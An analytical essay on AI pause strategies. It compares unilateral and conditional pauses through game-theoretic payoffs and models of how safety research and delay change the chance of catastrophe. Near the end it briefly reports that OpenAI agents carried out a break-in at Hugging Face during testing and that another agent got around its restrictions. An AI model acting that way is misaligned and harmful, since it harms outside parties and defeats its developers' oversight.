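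Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen. He places much of his hope in Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. If those companies stop and the others do not, the lead passes to developers who care less about safety. He has said a very well executed Plan C would have at least a 90 percent chance of working, though he expects reality to fall well short of that. Oliver Habryka, in an exchange quoted by Mowshowitz, found it wild to expect a lead of 6 to 12 months to be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that a complete unilateral stop would hurt Plan C, but thinks the effect of smaller steps is not obvious.

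In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C amounts in practice to racing, because each company that follows it believes it is the good one and must therefore go faster. If several companies follow it, they could end up in a Stag Hunt in which everyone races out of fear of the others. Alexander replies, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that if a global pause fails, his second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves.

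In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its capability research, defines the pause in its own terms, and moves its researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them. It starts training again if others do not follow.

The difference matters a good deal in a Stag Hunt. Suppose Ash and Birch are both racing in Table 2, so each expects a payoff of 3. If Ash stops for good, it gets 6 if Birch follows and 1 if Birch does not, so stopping is worthwhile only if Birch is more than 40 percent likely to follow. Suppose instead that Ash stops for a trial period, and loses 0.5 by falling behind if Birch keeps racing. Ash then gets 6 if Birch follows and 2.5 if Birch does not, so the trial is worthwhile if Birch is more than about 14 percent likely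 to follow.

A conditional pause can also work in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where stopping for good cannot. In Table 1, if Ash stops for good, Birch gets 7 by racing and 6 by stopping too, so it races. If Birch expects Ash to resume unless Birch stops too, racing gives it only 5 plus the value of its head start, so it will stop as long as the head start is worth less than 1.

Both calculations assume that Ash can tell whether Birch has followed. Irving himself sees this as a difficulty, because a company that promises a conditional pause must later use ambiguous evidence about its rivals' choices to decide whether to resume, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence. The events of 2026 support his view, since outsiders could not verify when Anthropic had planned to start training. Better measurements might help. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published figures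 on how well its successive base models predict text, and suggested using them to track and pace progress. But rivals could be compared only if all of them published such figures honestly.

A promise to stop only if everyone else agrees to stop is easier to make than a promise to stop first, and it is weaker evidence that a company is willing to stop. In March, protesters planned to ask the major AI companies for this conditional promise. *Open Thread 424*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that Hassabis had informally agreed to something similar, while Anthropic's new policy stopped short of a commitment. The critic at techtrenches.dev had described an earlier Anthropic pledge as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. Alexander had complained in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* that opponents confuse a mutual pause with a unilateral one. Irving's plan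 lies between the two, because one company accepts the disadvantage of stopping first but does not stay stopped alone.

None of the pauses of 2026 tested his plan. OpenAI made resuming training conditional on its own safeguards, and Anthropic made starting its next run conditional on its own security and alignment work. Neither offered to stay paused if its rivals paused too.

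## Does restraint make the technology safer?

OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to use their 2026 pauses to make their systems safer. If every rival held back in the same way, nobody would have a reason to hurry, and the remaining danger would depend on what researchers could do with the time.

### Where the models get their safety

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, cooperation alone could remove the danger, because every team already knows how to be safe and takes risks only because of the race. The model therefore includes no safety research.

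Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold could represent progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, or the readiness of institutions. In their model, the threshold rises whatever the firms do, so a firm that waits long enough will always be safe. If research stalled, the threshold would stop rising, and firms that kept to it would have to stop permanently.

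*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models companies whose safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system. This is closer to how real developers hope to become safe, but it requires a figure for how much a month of research achieves. In Gan's model, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

Gan derives his figure for the productivity of safety research from a judgment by the AI Futures Project that a government cap on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. He treats the cap as a one-year pause and calculates how productive research must be for a pause to have that effect. He therefore chose the model's most important number by assuming that delay works, so the model cannot be evidence that it does. Gan acknowledges this and writes that nobody has measured the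 productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

Each model depends on an assumption that safety researchers have not yet established. Armstrong and colleagues assume that complete safety is possible, Fudenberg and Koh assume that progress towards it is steady, and Gan assumes that lessons from today's systems will protect people from much stronger ones.

### The danger of standing still

A pause does not stop every kind of danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 2014. A *state risk* comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as living on a planet that asteroids can hit, and it builds up as long as the condition lasts. A *step risk* comes from a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

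Gan applies both ideas to AI. *State hazard* is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with every gain in capability. During a pause, step hazard stops accumulating but state hazard does not.

Suppose Ash must take ten steps to reach a powerful AI. Each step adds 0.03 to the total hazard, and each year with a system in use adds 0.01. If the total hazard is H, the chance of disaster is 1 − e^(−H). Ash can take one step a year and finish in ten years, or one step every two years and finish in twenty.

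**Table 17. Chance of disaster at two speeds (illustration)**

| Share of later hazard that a year of safety research removes | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 39% |
| 10% | 23% | 20% |
| 20% | 16% | 12% |

If research achieves nothing, going slowly makes Ash less safe, because the ten steps are as dangerous as before and Ash spends twice as long with a risky system in use. Delay makes Ash safer only when research reduces the danger of later steps by more than the danger added by the extra years.

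In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where racing companies faced a 75 percent risk, an extra month of delay at racing speed lowers the total hazard by 0.108 because the companies learn more about safety, but raises it by 0.026 because they are exposed for longer. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and even companies under a common rule would not slow down.

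Delay can add danger even when safety research works. Gan describes a case in which the hazard is the same at every level of capability, new steps carry no extra danger, and knowledge grows at a steady rate however fast the company develops. Suppose the hazard starts at 2 percent a month and research lowers it by about 5 percent a month. A fast developer and a slow one face the same hazard on any given date, but the slow one is exposed to it for longer before it finishes. A developer that takes 30 months has a 27 percent chance of disaster, compared with 21 percent for one that takes 18 months.

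This result also depends on the danger ending when development does. If the hazard kept falling at the same rate after the last step, the total chance of disaster would be 33 percent at either speed. Gan assumes the danger ends then because the AI, if still under control, might help align its successors.

### When a pause helps

Gan gives a test for a short pause, after which the developer carries on exactly as it would have done. The pause makes a catastrophe less likely if all the hazard still ahead, multiplied by the share of it that a month of research removes, is greater than the hazard of keeping the current system in use for that month.

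At the start of his 18-month scenario, the hazard ahead is 1.386. A month of research removes about 0.119 of that, while the system then in use adds only 0.002. Just before the final milestone, the current system's hazard is about 0.6 a month and almost no hazard lies ahead, so a month's pause would carry about a 44 percent chance of catastrophe and protect against very little. A pause stops reducing the total hazard at month 15.9.

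A government that waits for clear evidence of danger could therefore order its pause too late. But the calculation assumes that the current system stays in use. A late pause is much less risky if a developer can withdraw a dangerous system and go back to a safer one, though withdrawal is impossible once anyone has published the system's weights.

A pause may also come too early, because stronger AI may be better at safety research and methods developed on weak systems may not work on strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a one-year pause in which the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. If research is equally productive throughout and its lessons last, pausing at once is best and lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months but half of early knowledge is lost, it is best to wait until month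 9.2. Even in this case, the most favorable to waiting, the delay only lowers the risk from 30 to 27 percent.

### How much research would have to achieve

The productivity of research matters much more than these differences in timing. In Table 18, which uses figures from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the dangers of the technology itself are the same in every row.

**Table 18. Chance of catastrophe at different levels of research productivity**

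| Productivity compared with Gan's assumption | No pause | One-year pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 60% |
| The same | 75% | 40% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 25% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 15% |
| 2 times | 32% | 6% |

Rivals could keep the same agreement equally well and be left with a 60 percent risk or a 6 percent risk. Game theory might help explain whether they would keep it, but they can learn which row they are in only through safety research.

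A government could try to avoid the problem by limiting the danger directly. The AI Futures Project proposes capping each company's risk at, for example, 1 percent a month. It also estimates that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped, which limits how long they can wait. Gan asks when a government can promise to keep to both the risk cap and the time limit.

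Without safety research, the final system's hazard in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times the cap. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of a company's computing power, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes longer than 30 months, and no rule can fulfill both promises. If racing carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 and the cap stayed the same, the minimum productivity would be about 35 percent of what he assumes.

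Those minimums leave no computing power for building the system. Under Gan's practical plan, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows the original development path a year late. By then its computing power has grown enough that development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The company keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is still 8 percent. Customers also get no service until development is finished.

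Extra computing power is a poor substitute for time in this model. Putting all computing power into safety research gives it 20 times the usual amount but makes it only 2.7 times as fast. That speedup is another of Gan's assumptions. If researchers could use the extra computing power more effectively, they would need less delay.

### Danger that does not end

Nuclear weapons have no final milestone after which the danger ends. If the hazard stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of disaster over a century is 63 percent, and disaster is eventually certain. A society has a chance of avoiding disaster forever only if the hazard falls quickly enough that its sum over all time is finite. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves every ten years, the sum is 0.01 × 10/ln 2, or 0.144, so the chance that disaster ever happens is about 13 percent.

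Table 19 applies this to nuclear war. The highest figure is David Gross's estimate of 2 percent a year, but the record since 1945 is also compatible with 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

**Table 19. Chance of nuclear war**

| Hazard now, per year | Over a century, if it stays the same | Over all time, if it halves every 50 years | Over all time, if it halves every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 7% | 1% |
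| 1% | 63% | 51% | 13% |
| 2% | 86% | 76% | 25% |

Today's hazard is very uncertain, but long-run risk also depends heavily on how the hazard changes. A yearly hazard of 2 percent that halves every ten years carries less risk over all time than a constant 1 percent hazard carries over one century. Deterrence that keeps the yearly risk at its present level is therefore not enough for the long run. States also have to lower the risk, for example by making false alarms rarer.

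These are chances of war, not of extinction, but they are still large compared with natural risks. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance a year of ending humanity. If the chance of nuclear war were only 0.1 percent a year, and only one such war in a hundred ended civilization, the yearly risk from nuclear war would still be more than eight times as great.

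Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue against slowing technological progress in general. Suppose the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Society then has to pass through each dangerous level to reach a safe one, and moving faster reduces the time it spends at each. If it stops at a level where the hazard is above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain. In one of their examples, where society has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely and faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises its chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. They add that richer societies can afford to give up more for safety, so the hazard may first rise with wealth and then fall.

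Their argument is weaker for step risks. If each new technology carries a fixed danger, speed makes no difference to the total risk, because society takes the same risks sooner or later. If developing technologies in quick succession makes each one more dangerous, going faster increases the total risk. In either case, stopping for good is safest if existing technology is harmless.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that everything affecting the hazard, including protective technologies, speeds up together. In their counterexample, safety measures improve on their own schedule, and speeding up only the dangerous technology can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. Supporters of a slower pace, who want to slow AI capabilities while safety research continues, worry about a similar situation.

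The disagreement is therefore largely about whether safety comes mostly from stronger technology, in which case delay postpones it, or from research that can proceed without stronger systems, in which case delay gives that research time to catch up. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high, but they do not claim that regulating risky technologies is a mistake.

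Delaying AI could also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that state risks would keep accumulating during a delay, and that a superintelligence might be able to prevent all further existential risks. Suppose those other risks came to 0.1 percent a year and a safe superintelligence would end them. Waiting ten years would then lower the chance of survival by about 1 percentage point, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. The reduction in Gan's scenario is well above this threshold, but a delay that taught researchers nothing would not be worthwhile.

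### What 2026 has shown so far

The best reason for hope is that AI may now be able to do much of the safety research. According to Gan, Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, a year's delay could improve safety more now than it would have then. Gan's paper is a small example of AI speeding up research. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked all the output himself.

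However, algebra is easier to check than whether an AI will behave well when it is more powerful than its testers. If AI can produce safety research faster than people can judge it, checking will become the bottleneck. Relying on AI for this work also complicates a pause, because a company that stops improving its models also stops improving the AI that does its safety research.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that restraint makes the technology safer. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during testing, and no company chose it, so an agreement not to race might not have prevented it. Competition may have made OpenAI less careful, but a developer with no rivals would also have to test powerful agents.

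OpenAI's later pauses fit both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. The company paused when it found failures in its systems, and in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra it did so before the public could use the model. But another agent got around its restrictions in September, after the August pause, so a pessimist can say that the company learned to detect the problem but not to fix it.

The August pause was too short to settle the question. At the rate Gan assumes, two weeks of research would remove only about 4 percent of later hazard, so another failure in September would be unsurprising even if safety research worked well. The number of incidents is also a poor measure of progress while companies are building more capable agents and giving them more to do.

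A better test would hold capability fixed. Researchers could apply this year's safety methods to last year's models and run the same evaluations to see how much less often the models break their limits. This would show how much a year of research achieved. Trying the same methods on the newest models would then show how much of that improvement remains when capability increases. Gan's results depend most on these two facts. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could help to gather them, because some of the newest models are available only inside the companies.
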